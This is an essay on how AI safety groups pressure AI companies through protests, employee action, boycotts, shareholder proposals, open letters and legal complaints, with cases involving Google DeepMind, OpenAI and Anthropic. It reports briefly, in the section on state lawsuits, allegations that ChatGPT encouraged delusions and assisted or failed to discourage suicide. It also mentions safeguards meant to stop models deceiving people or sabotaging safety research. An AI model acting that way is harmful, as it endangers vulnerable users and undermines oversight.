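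Whether a joke helps a campaign depends on what the joke is about. In Serbia around 2000, the youth movement Otpor put a picture of the dictator Slobodan Milošević on a barrel and invited shoppers to hit it with a stick. The police couldn't find the owners, so they took the barrel away, and photographs of them doing so made the government look silly. Ridicule worked because Otpor wanted people to stop being afraid of Milošević. AI safety groups want people to take AI more seriously, so jokes about killer robots work against them, while jokes about the companies don't.

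One protester outside Google DeepMind complained to Loubser that AI companies escape the kind of regulation that applies to a meat packer or a hairdresser, which would be a good subject for such a joke. British food businesses get a hygiene rating from zero to five, which many display in the window. Volunteers in white coats could stage an inspection at an AI company's front door, find no paperwork and award it a zero. The picture would be funny, and anyone who has eaten in a British café would understand it.

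## Pressure on AI companies through employees, customers and shareholders

A mock hygiene rating harms an AI company only if it affects someone the company needs. Companies need staff, customers and investors, and a good enough reputation to keep politicians from regulating them more strictly.

| Lever | What the company could lose | What outside volunteers can do | What only insiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
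| Employees | Scarce researchers and engineers | Leaflet at the door, write to staff they know, help people who leave | Refuse work, resign, report wrongdoing |
| Customers | Revenue | Cancel, and ask their employer or university to cancel | Cancel a large business contract |
| Investors | Access to capital, or directors' jobs | Buy a few shares and file a proposal | Vote a large block of shares |
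| Reputation | Politicians' and the public's trust | Publicize broken promises | Confirm them with inside knowledge |

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's best-known company campaign targeted Google's reputation. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no country enforces. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, accuses the company of breaking two of them. One is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The other is to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the testing.

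Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini said the release was only "experimental", though Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission on April 9 in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and Google wouldn't tell them whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google published a short report 22 days after the release. A longer one on April 28 mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

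After PauseAI staged its mock trial in June, volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) appeared on August 29 with 63 signatures, from 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Eight of the MPs were Greens or Welsh nationalists, and only three belonged to the governing Labour Party. The list was broad, but few signers had much influence over ministers.

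The campaign's clearest result was that Google, in response to a journalist's questions, disclosed information it had withheld for months. PauseAI UK gave the story to TIME before publication, and Google told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. Google still denied breaking any promise and told Nolan that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the institute.

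On November 18, less than three months later, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote that the institute had received early access, and named the same three private testers. This partly met the letter's demand that Google name its testers and give the dates of their work. But the post gave no dates, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does not name the third-party evaluators who tested the model for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

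The letter may have helped, since Google afterwards changed the practice that TIME had exposed. But there are at least three other explanations. Google may have gone back to its usual practice, since Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company has worked with the institute on testing since November 2023. It may have been influenced by talks with the institute over a wider research agreement, which was announced three weeks after the Gemini 3 launch and had probably been under negotiation for some time. Or it may have been responding to press criticism, which began in April, well before the letter.

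The third explanation is European law. Google had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases. The law behind the code began to apply to new models on August 2, four weeks before the letter, and Google's Gemini 3 report uses the European term "systemic risk". A legal duty to bring in outside testers would give Google a good reason to do so even without the complaint from 63 politicians.

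It isn't clear whether the institute had seen earlier Gemini models before release, or whether other companies gave it more access that autumn. The letter would look less important if OpenAI and xAI did so without receiving one. When a member of Parliament asked about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in January 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on which models it can test. On the available evidence, the letter was probably the main reason for the disclosure to TIME and at most part of the reason for the early access.

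Some people who work on AI safety disliked the campaign. One argued online that Google had promised to report on its models publicly but hadn't promised a date, and that a same-day deadline could lead to rushed tests. He later accepted that Google hadn't fully complied, but said he didn't care much about these particular commitments. A defender of the campaign replied that the late report mattered mainly because it suggested Google hadn't tested the model thoroughly before release.

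### What employees can threaten

Frontier AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million. Losing these researchers slows a company down and may strengthen a rival. Staff can also describe what happens inside the company, which makes their warnings more newsworthy than a volunteer's.

Google's Project Maven is the usual example of successful employee pressure. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The signers were only about 5% of the workforce, but the contract was tiny for Google, reportedly worth at least $9 million at first. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors,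 and in February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge.

Employees can win much larger concessions when many more of them act together. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The threat was credible because nearly all the staff made it and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The employees used their power to restore a chief executive, which shows that they won't necessarily use it to push for caution.

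Nearly 1,400 AI workers signed an open letter in 2026. That many signatures can show lawmakers that people in the industry are concerned. The pressure on employers depends less on the total than on how many signers work on the same team and would quit if their company ignored them. Fifty people who train one company's largest model could delay it more by quitting than a thousand people scattered across the industry could.

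On October 8, 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further and urged people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. Departures could deprive the companies of skill and respectability. But the people most likely to heed him are those who would otherwise argue for caution inside, and a company can replace them with people who worry less. Leaving makes the most sense for people whose work mainly makes models more capable. The choice is harder for people who test for dangerous capabilities, because their replacements might be less willing to report bad results.

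Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic after four months shows that an employee's departure can matter even if losing their work barely affects the company. But if the colleagues who vouched for him had all left too, journalists would have had fewer current employees to ask.

Employees may also have less leverage in future, because the companies are trying to automate AI research. Threatening to resign puts less pressure on a company that can use software to do the work.

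Volunteers can make it easier for employees to resign from AI companies. They could introduce them to other employers, or hand out a short guide to the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. Pickets at offices are another way to reach staff, if the message is for them. On October 20, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI as part of a walkout in 50 American cities. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports signs about Big Tech's lack of a mandate and the water that data centers use. An OpenAI engineer might have agreed with both messages without knowing what the protesters wanted her to do.

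### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026 and grew quickly after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War on February 28. Data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) suggest that the reaction was sharp but limited.

| Measure, United States | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT app uninstalls, February 28 | Up 295% on the day before |
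| ChatGPT one-star reviews, February 28 | Up 775% on the day before |
| ChatGPT website visits, March 1 | Down 17% on the week before |
| ChatGPT daily app users, around March 1 | Down 2% on the week before |

If few people normally uninstall an app, it can keep most of its users even when uninstalls quadruple. Many of those who left may also have been light users. The fall in website visits was more serious, but one weekend is too short to tell whether people stayed away.

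ChatGPT uninstalls remained high, at 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had more users than a year earlier and faced stronger competitors. The boycott can't have caused OpenAI to miss its target of a billion weekly users, because the deadline was the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

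The campaign's own totals are hard to interpret. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports a claim that 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a message or registering on the website. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* cites a claim of 2.5 million signatures. If all 1.5 million had been paying $20 a month and cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million, less than 3% of its roughly $13 billion in revenue for 2025. If only a tenth were paying customers who cancelled, the loss would have been $36 million, about 0.3%.

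A boycott can work without hurting sales much. The sociologist Brayden King studied the boycotts of American companies that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got more media attention and when their sales or reputation were already declining. Roughly a quarter of the boycotts he studied won some concession. Most boycotts never get into a national newspaper, so the usual success rate is probably much lower.

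OpenAI's response fits King's account. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days the company revised the contract's wording on surveillance, though it kept the contract. Customers, employees and journalists had all been criticizing the deal, so nobody can say how much the cancellations contributed to the change.

A more basic problem for a group that wants a pause was that many people who left ChatGPT switched to another frontier developer. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose to first place in Apple's American app store, and its subscription revenue in the app jumped by 28% one day and 25% the next. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, so switching made sense as a protest against the contract, but not as a protest against the AI race, since the money went to another company in that race. A volunteer who wants to slow the industry would have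 to ask people to cancel without replacing the service, which is a much bigger sacrifice, or tie the boycott to a safety demand that any developer could meet.

Volunteers might do better to approach organizations than individual customers. A university or trade union that threatens to cancel thousands of accounts has a contact at the company and can say exactly what would persuade it to keep them, whereas a person who deletes an app usually can't.

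### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders can put requests to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Under American rules adopted in 2020, someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can file a proposal. Companies can ask to leave some proposals out, and most results are only advisory. Directors may still respond to a large vote, because the same investors can vote against them.

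At several technology companies, founders hold special shares with extra votes. If they oppose a proposal, the result is:

overall support = (1 − insiders' share of votes) × support among everyone else

Suppose insiders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that 40% of the outside vote favors. Overall support is 0.49 × 0.40 = 19.6%, which a newspaper would report as a heavy defeat. Even with every outside vote, the proposal would get only 49%.

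The figure falls further when outside shareholders don't vote, since insiders nearly always do. If holders of a fifth of the outside votes don't vote, the same 40% support among the rest shows up as about 17%.

The table applies the formula to four AI proposals, assuming that everyone voted and insiders voted against. The figures are approximate.

| Company and year | Request | Insiders' votes | Overall support | Support among the rest |
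|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 51% | 18% | 37% |
| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 61% | 17% | 44% |
| Amazon, 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Under 1% | 21% | 21% |

Meta's proposal received a smaller share of the overall vote than Microsoft's, but about twice as much support among outside investors. Founders' votes can't explain the poor result at Amazon. A later proposal at Microsoft about where the company gets its training data received about 36% of the vote in December 2024.

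Investors backed requests for information about risks that could lead to lawsuits or embarrassment. A group could use the same approach to ask how a company decides whether a model is safe to release. None of the proposals above called for a pause, or even limits on how capable models become. Shareholders who voted to stop building stronger models would be giving up the growth they bought the shares for.

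Founders' control also makes it hard to resubmit a proposal repeatedly. Under the 2020 rules, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on three times in five years if its latest result was below 25%. At a company where insiders hold 51% of the votes, a proposal needs slightly more than half of the outside vote to reach 25%. Campaigners there can use a proposal to get a meeting with the company or an article in the financial press, but they are unlikely to win the vote.

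### The statement before Anthropic's share sale

Campaigners can also try to make investors nervous from outside. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), King and Sarah Soule examined protests against American companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. Around the time of a protest, the company's share price fell by an average of about 0.4% to 1% relative to what the wider market would have predicted. The falls were larger when protests concerned workers or consumers or received more coverage, and smaller when the press had already covered the company heavily. Investors in AI companies already read about them every day, so they are unlikely to learn much from a picket.

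The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a more ambitious attempt on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". The signers include the leaders of PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and Humans in Control. They also include Nobel laureates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three more specific charges from the organizers:

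- that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it
- that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February
- that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills

The last charge has some support in Anthropic's requests for changes to SB 1047, though the company later endorsed SB 53.

The share sale went ahead without visible damage. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Big investors usually place their orders before such a sale, so a statement published one day earlier had little time to affect the price. An effect of the size that King and Soule found would have been 40 cents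 to a dollar a share, too small to notice beside a first-day gain of about $14.

The statement could still affect recruits, lawmakers and customers who chose Anthropic because they thought it was safer. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it as a challenge to the company's safety branding, which may take months to have an effect. But the signers asked readers only to "reject" what they called Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power. The letter to Google DeepMind contained three requests, and anyone could check whether the company had met them. A coalition that includes both PauseAI and accelerationists would have struggled to agree on even one such request.

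### Whether pressure on careful companies helps careless ones

Campaigners tend to have the most influence over companies that have made promises. PauseAI UK chose Google partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but other companies' safety reporting was no better. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google had taken. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, according to Nolan.

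If campaigners punish only broken promises, companies may stop making promises. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. On that view, a campaign that drives away Anthropic's staff or investors could leave the lead to a company that takes fewer precautions.

The argument is stronger for some demands than others. A company that pauses alone, or loses its best researchers to a rival, may well fall behind. Giving government testers a model a few weeks early would set it back much less, and probably wouldn't put xAI ahead. The argument also assumes that the careful company behaves better, which the signers of the November statement dispute. If nobody may criticize a company for fear of helping a worse one, it can weaken its promises without hurting its reputation.

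Campaigners can reduce the problem by putting the same questions to every company. Whenever a frontier developer releases a major model, PauseAI could ask that day who tested it beforehand and when the results will appear, and publish the companies' answers side by side. A company that answered fully would gain from the comparison, though companies that care little about their reputation could still ignore the questions. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that voluntary commitments weren't working and that it was time for "real regulation", which would bind xAI as well as Google.

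## Legal complaints, court briefs and appeals to attorneys general

Courts enforce the duties AI companies have under statutes, their founding documents, and the general law on negligence and consumer protection, but not voluntary commitments like the one Google made in Seoul. Campaigners can act on these duties in three ways. Anyone can send a complaint asking an official, usually a state attorney general, to enforce a law, though the official is mostly free to ignore it. A group with a lawyer can offer a court an amicus brief, a legal argument in a case between other people, but the judge can decline to read it. A lawsuit forces a judge to respond, but only a claimant with a recognized injury can bring one.

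Success can also mean several things. A legal win obliges a company or government to do something, and a disclosure gives outsiders new information. Publicity may help a campaign without doing either.

### Why extinction is hard to sue over

US federal courts hear a case only if the claimant has standing. To have standing, the claimant must show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it.

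Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. His claims included defective design and failure to warn. He set them out in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September. In the order, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge quotes one allegation after another and emphasizes the words "could", "may" and "potential", because a threatened injury has to be "certainly impending". Hunt hadn't shown that AI would affect him differently from other residents, and his expertise didn't count as an injury. Banning OpenAI would also leave its competitors free to offer similar systems in Hawaii.

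A claim based on the risk of extinction does badly on all of these tests. Extinction would happen to everyone, experts disagree about how likely it is, and stopping one company might not prevent it. A lawsuit that waited until the injury was certain would come too late. The judge also cited a 2024 case in which another court reminded people suing OpenAI over AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

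*OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the court allowed Hunt to amend most of his claims, and that by October OpenAI was making the same objections again. Courts have been strict about present-day harms as well. In July 2026, a federal court in California considered a complaint that Google had switched on its Gemini AI in people's email by default. Inside Class Actions reports that the claimants failed because they described what the tool could do, without facts showing that it had used their data.

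State courts can have looser rules about who may sue. Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts accept technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for suing, and the judge replied that federal courts are stricter. A campaigner with a similar claim might get further by starting in a state court, but would still have to prove that the company broke the law.

### How OpenAI's restructuring reached two attorneys general

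Attorneys general can sue without having suffered an injury themselves. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there, including those incorporated in other states.

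OpenAI's nonprofit added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money, but kept control of it and capped investors' profits. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

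Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October after seeing news of the plan, so campaigners didn't have to persuade her to look into it. They could still influence what she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for.

A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on April 9, 2025, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), dated April 17, focused on who would control AGI. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Fortune. The letter asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation of how the plan served OpenAI's mission, and to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control.

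On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The letter's organizers replied in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) that this might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had to give more detail. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that the April 9 petition contained serious misconceptions.

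OpenAI changed its plan eighteen days after the open letter, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the letter caused the change. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI mentioned civic leaders as well as the two attorneys general in its announcement, so outside pressure probably had some effect. But the attorneys general had the power to take OpenAI to court, and Jennings had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, so she wasn't relying on campaigners for her legal analysis.

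### What campaigners asked for and what they got

Both offices finished their reviews in late October 2025 and agreed, with conditions, not to object to the restructuring. The table compares the result with the safeguards that the organizers sought to preserve with their April letter. It draws mainly on their own assessment, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
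|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit controls the business | No | It appoints the directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's powers and the new agreements |
| Most directors are independent | No commitment | Yes |
| Investors' profits are capped | No | No, but the nonprofit holds 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion |
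| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI stops competing with, and helps, a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first | Not by default | OpenAI keeps the promise in its published charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The organizers had asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, but it went ahead. Campaigners kept one of the seven safeguards in full and four in weaker form, and lost the other two. The organizers called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

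The most important condition for AI safety is that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. No march or letter to a lawmaker has yet produced a legal win like this for the groups, although OpenAI's own directors decide whether to use the power to halt a release.

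Those directors may find it hard to be strict. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the organizers fear this will reward the nonprofit for choosing speed over caution. Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because no one had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the company.

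California can at least check on OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior people from the company to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The company must also publish a report on its mission every year, which volunteers can read and question. But because the agreement is between OpenAI and the attorney general, a volunteer who thinks OpenAI has broken it can't count on being able to sue, and in practice would have to send another complaint.

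### The briefs in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk was trying to stop the same restructuring in court. Unlike the campaigners, he had a personal stake, because he had co-founded OpenAI and put in $38 million in its first years.

On December 29, 2024, two days after OpenAI published its plan, Encode (2024) filed an amicus brief supporting an injunction. Encode argued that blocking the conversion would serve the public, and its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) presented the group as uniquely qualified to speak for the public interest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but denied the injunction in March 2025. She considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also wrote that the public interest at stake probably justified an early trial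 on that question.

That sounds like Encode's argument, but judges must consider the public interest whenever someone asks for an injunction, so the judge might have written the same thing without the brief.

Twelve former OpenAI employees were less successful than Encode. In April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief in which they accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The judge declined because she didn't find it helpful for the order she was writing. She had already ruled on the injunction by then, which may be why the court accepted Encode's brief but not theirs. The filing still got insiders' criticism into the press. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, put one employee's description of Sam Altman as a "person of low integrity" in the headline.

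On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the trial didn't resolve the briefs' main argument. The conditions set by the attorneys general didn't depend on Musk winning and remained in place.

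### The first test of SB 53

SB 53, the California law that Encode co-sponsored, makes some voluntary promises legally binding. A large developer chooses its own safety framework but must follow it once it is published. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model had reached the "high" threshold, but the Midas Project found no sign of those safeguards.

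OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune. Complainants can wait a long time without knowing whether anyone is working on their case. The immediate results were publicity and a clearer public statement of how OpenAI interprets its own rules.

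The complaint still shows that the law gave volunteers a new option. When Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late, PauseAI UK had to rely on embarrassing the company. A Californian volunteer who finds a similar gap can now write to an official, and the work is mostly comparing two public documents. But companies may respond by writing vaguer frameworks, just as public pressure over broken promises may lead them to promise less.

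### Suing a government for negligence

Campaigners can also sue a government for failing to protect people. After PauseAI's training weekend in Brussels in February 2026, participants started a volunteer-lawyer initiative to explore litigation over governments' negligence on AI risk. Da Rui and Fournes mention the initiative only briefly in a list of achievements and report no lawsuit, so it was probably still at the research stage in mid-2026.

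The best-known precedent comes from climate law. The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, and 900 citizens argued that the Netherlands was breaching its duty of care by doing too little about emissions. In 2015, a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. *Current Trends in Climate Litigation* (Preston, 2025) describes the case as the first successful challenge to the adequacy of a national government's efforts to reduce emissions.

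The case rested on Dutch tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and the court used human rights to decide what the duty of care required, as Chatham House explains. Lawyers could try the same combination for AI, arguing that a state aware of a grave danger to its citizens' lives has to take reasonable steps against it.

They would have trouble saying which steps are needed. Climate scientists and governments had already discussed emissions cuts of 25% to 40% for rich countries, so the Dutch court could take the bottom of an accepted range. AI has no comparable number, so a judge who accepted that the risk was serious would still have to choose between a pause, a licensing system and more research, and courts usually leave such choices to politicians.

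In a later Dutch case over PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, the court dismissed every claim against the state, according to the law firm Freshfields. It cited Urgenda itself when it held that the government has broad discretion and that judges can't tell the legislature to pass a law with specific content. Plaintiffs in an AI lawsuit might therefore do better to ask for something modest, such as an official assessment of the risk. Even a losing case could reveal what ministers knew and what they had done about it, if they had to explain this in court. But the plaintiffs might then have to pay part of the state's legal costs, as the losing side does in much of Europe.

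### What the state suits against OpenAI are about

Attorneys general had begun suing OpenAI by mid-2026, but not over extinction. Florida sued first, on June 1. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at great risk (Fortune (2026)). The complaint includes claims under the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices and under common law.

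Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Jacob Coxon had resigned five weeks earlier. Cases like these usually take months to prepare, so his warning may have affected their timing but probably wasn't the reason for them.

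Claims of consumer harm are much better suited to court than claims about a future catastrophe, because the victims are identifiable and a jury can compare what the company told parents with what the chatbot told their children. But AI safety groups can't take credit for these consumer lawsuits.

The grassroots groups share one argument with the states. Florida alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety and ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and the groups say the same about the race to superintelligence. If the cases go to trial, internal documents about rushed testing could come out. Those documents might help the groups more than the verdict, because a settlement would more likely bring age checks, warnings and payments than limits on training stronger models.

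### Subpoenas and other costs

Going to court also lets the other side demand information. During the Musk case, OpenAI sent subpoenas demanding documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, NBC News reported in 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Two of the nonprofits, Encode and the Midas Project, said he didn't fund them.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena covered his private messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's claims. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had chosen to join the case by filing its brief, so questions about its funding were normal. That is a fair reason to ask about funding, but it only weakly justifies asking about a state bill.

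Encode objected to the demand and got sympathetic press coverage. Smaller groups may suffer more. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project afterwards, and that one of them cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project hadn't filed a brief in the case, so a group can't avoid this risk just by staying out of court.

Legal work also leaves most volunteers with little to do. Four people signed the November statement on OpenAI's restructuring: a former OpenAI employee, two people from a legal advocacy organization, and Calvin. Volunteers can look for broken promises and gather documents, but a group should find a lawyer before it files anything. It should also have its funding records in order, since an opponent is likely to ask for those first.

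## Organizing methods taken from the civil rights and climate movements

Legal work needs only a few specialists, but most other tactics need many volunteers who keep coming back. AI safety groups have learned much of what they know about recruiting and keeping volunteers from the civil rights and climate movements. According to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), two co-founders of the climate group 350.org now run American AI groups: Jon Warnow leads Humans in Control, and Phil Aroneanu leads Irreplaceable, which campaigns for AI regulation.

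### Volunteers who train volunteers

In the 1940s, Ella Baker ran leadership workshops for the NAACP, a national civil rights organization. Rosa Parks attended one about a decade before she refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery. Baker distrusted movements that depended on a famous leader, and in 1960 she helped students found the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which taught local people to run their own campaigns. The committee developed local leaders in Mississippi towns where Black residents risked losing their jobs or worse if they tried to register to vote. This evidence for her approach is historical, so nobody can say how another method would have worked there.

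In what PauseAI calls recursive organizing, a chapter leader is supposed to teach the people around them to do the work, then help the best of them become leaders too. Humans in Control (2026) calls its layers of volunteer leaders a "snowflake" model, a term associated with Marshall Ganz, who left Harvard in 1964 to volunteer in Mississippi and later trained organizers for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

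Baker's students often lived in the towns they organized, but PauseAI's volunteers are scattered over many countries, so the group brings them together at conferences. At the first, in London in June 2025, dozens of volunteers learned organizing and some AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. Chapters in Britain, France, Germany, Czechia and Australia kept growing afterwards, and new ones started in Romania and Spain. After the Brussels conference in February 2026, participants founded the Belgian chapter and put on what da Rui and Fournes call Czechia's largest AI safety events of the year. People who travel abroad for a training weekend are already keen, so some of this would probably have happened without the conferences.

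Whether such training makes a group grow depends heavily on how many people stay. Suppose a group has 100 organizers and each trains one more every six months. If everyone stays, the group will have 10,000 organizers in a little over three years. If a third of the organizers leave every six months, reaching 10,000 takes eight years, and if half leave, the group never grows. PauseAI's German chapter tries to limit such losses by making sure a local group can survive its leader's departure.

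### Why some people turn up

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilizing from organizing. A group mobilizes when it asks as many people as possible to do one thing, such as send an email. It organizes when it gives people responsibility and builds relationships among them, so that they can do more next time. Han compared more and less active local chapters of two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors, and found that the most active chapters did both.

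Those chapters may have attracted keener people to begin with. But in three field experiments that Han published in 2016, people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the organization approached them more personally. Han's work suggests that PauseAI needs both its email tool, which mobilizes people, and its local groups, which organize them, and that it shouldn't expect the emails to produce leaders by themselves.

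During Freedom Summer in 1964, hundreds of mostly white northern students went to Mississippi to help register Black voters. Racists murdered three of the campaign's workers at the start. In a 1986 study, Doug McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 239 who were accepted but withdrew. Both groups strongly believed in the cause, but those who went had more experience of activism, belonged to more organizations and knew more of the other volunteers.

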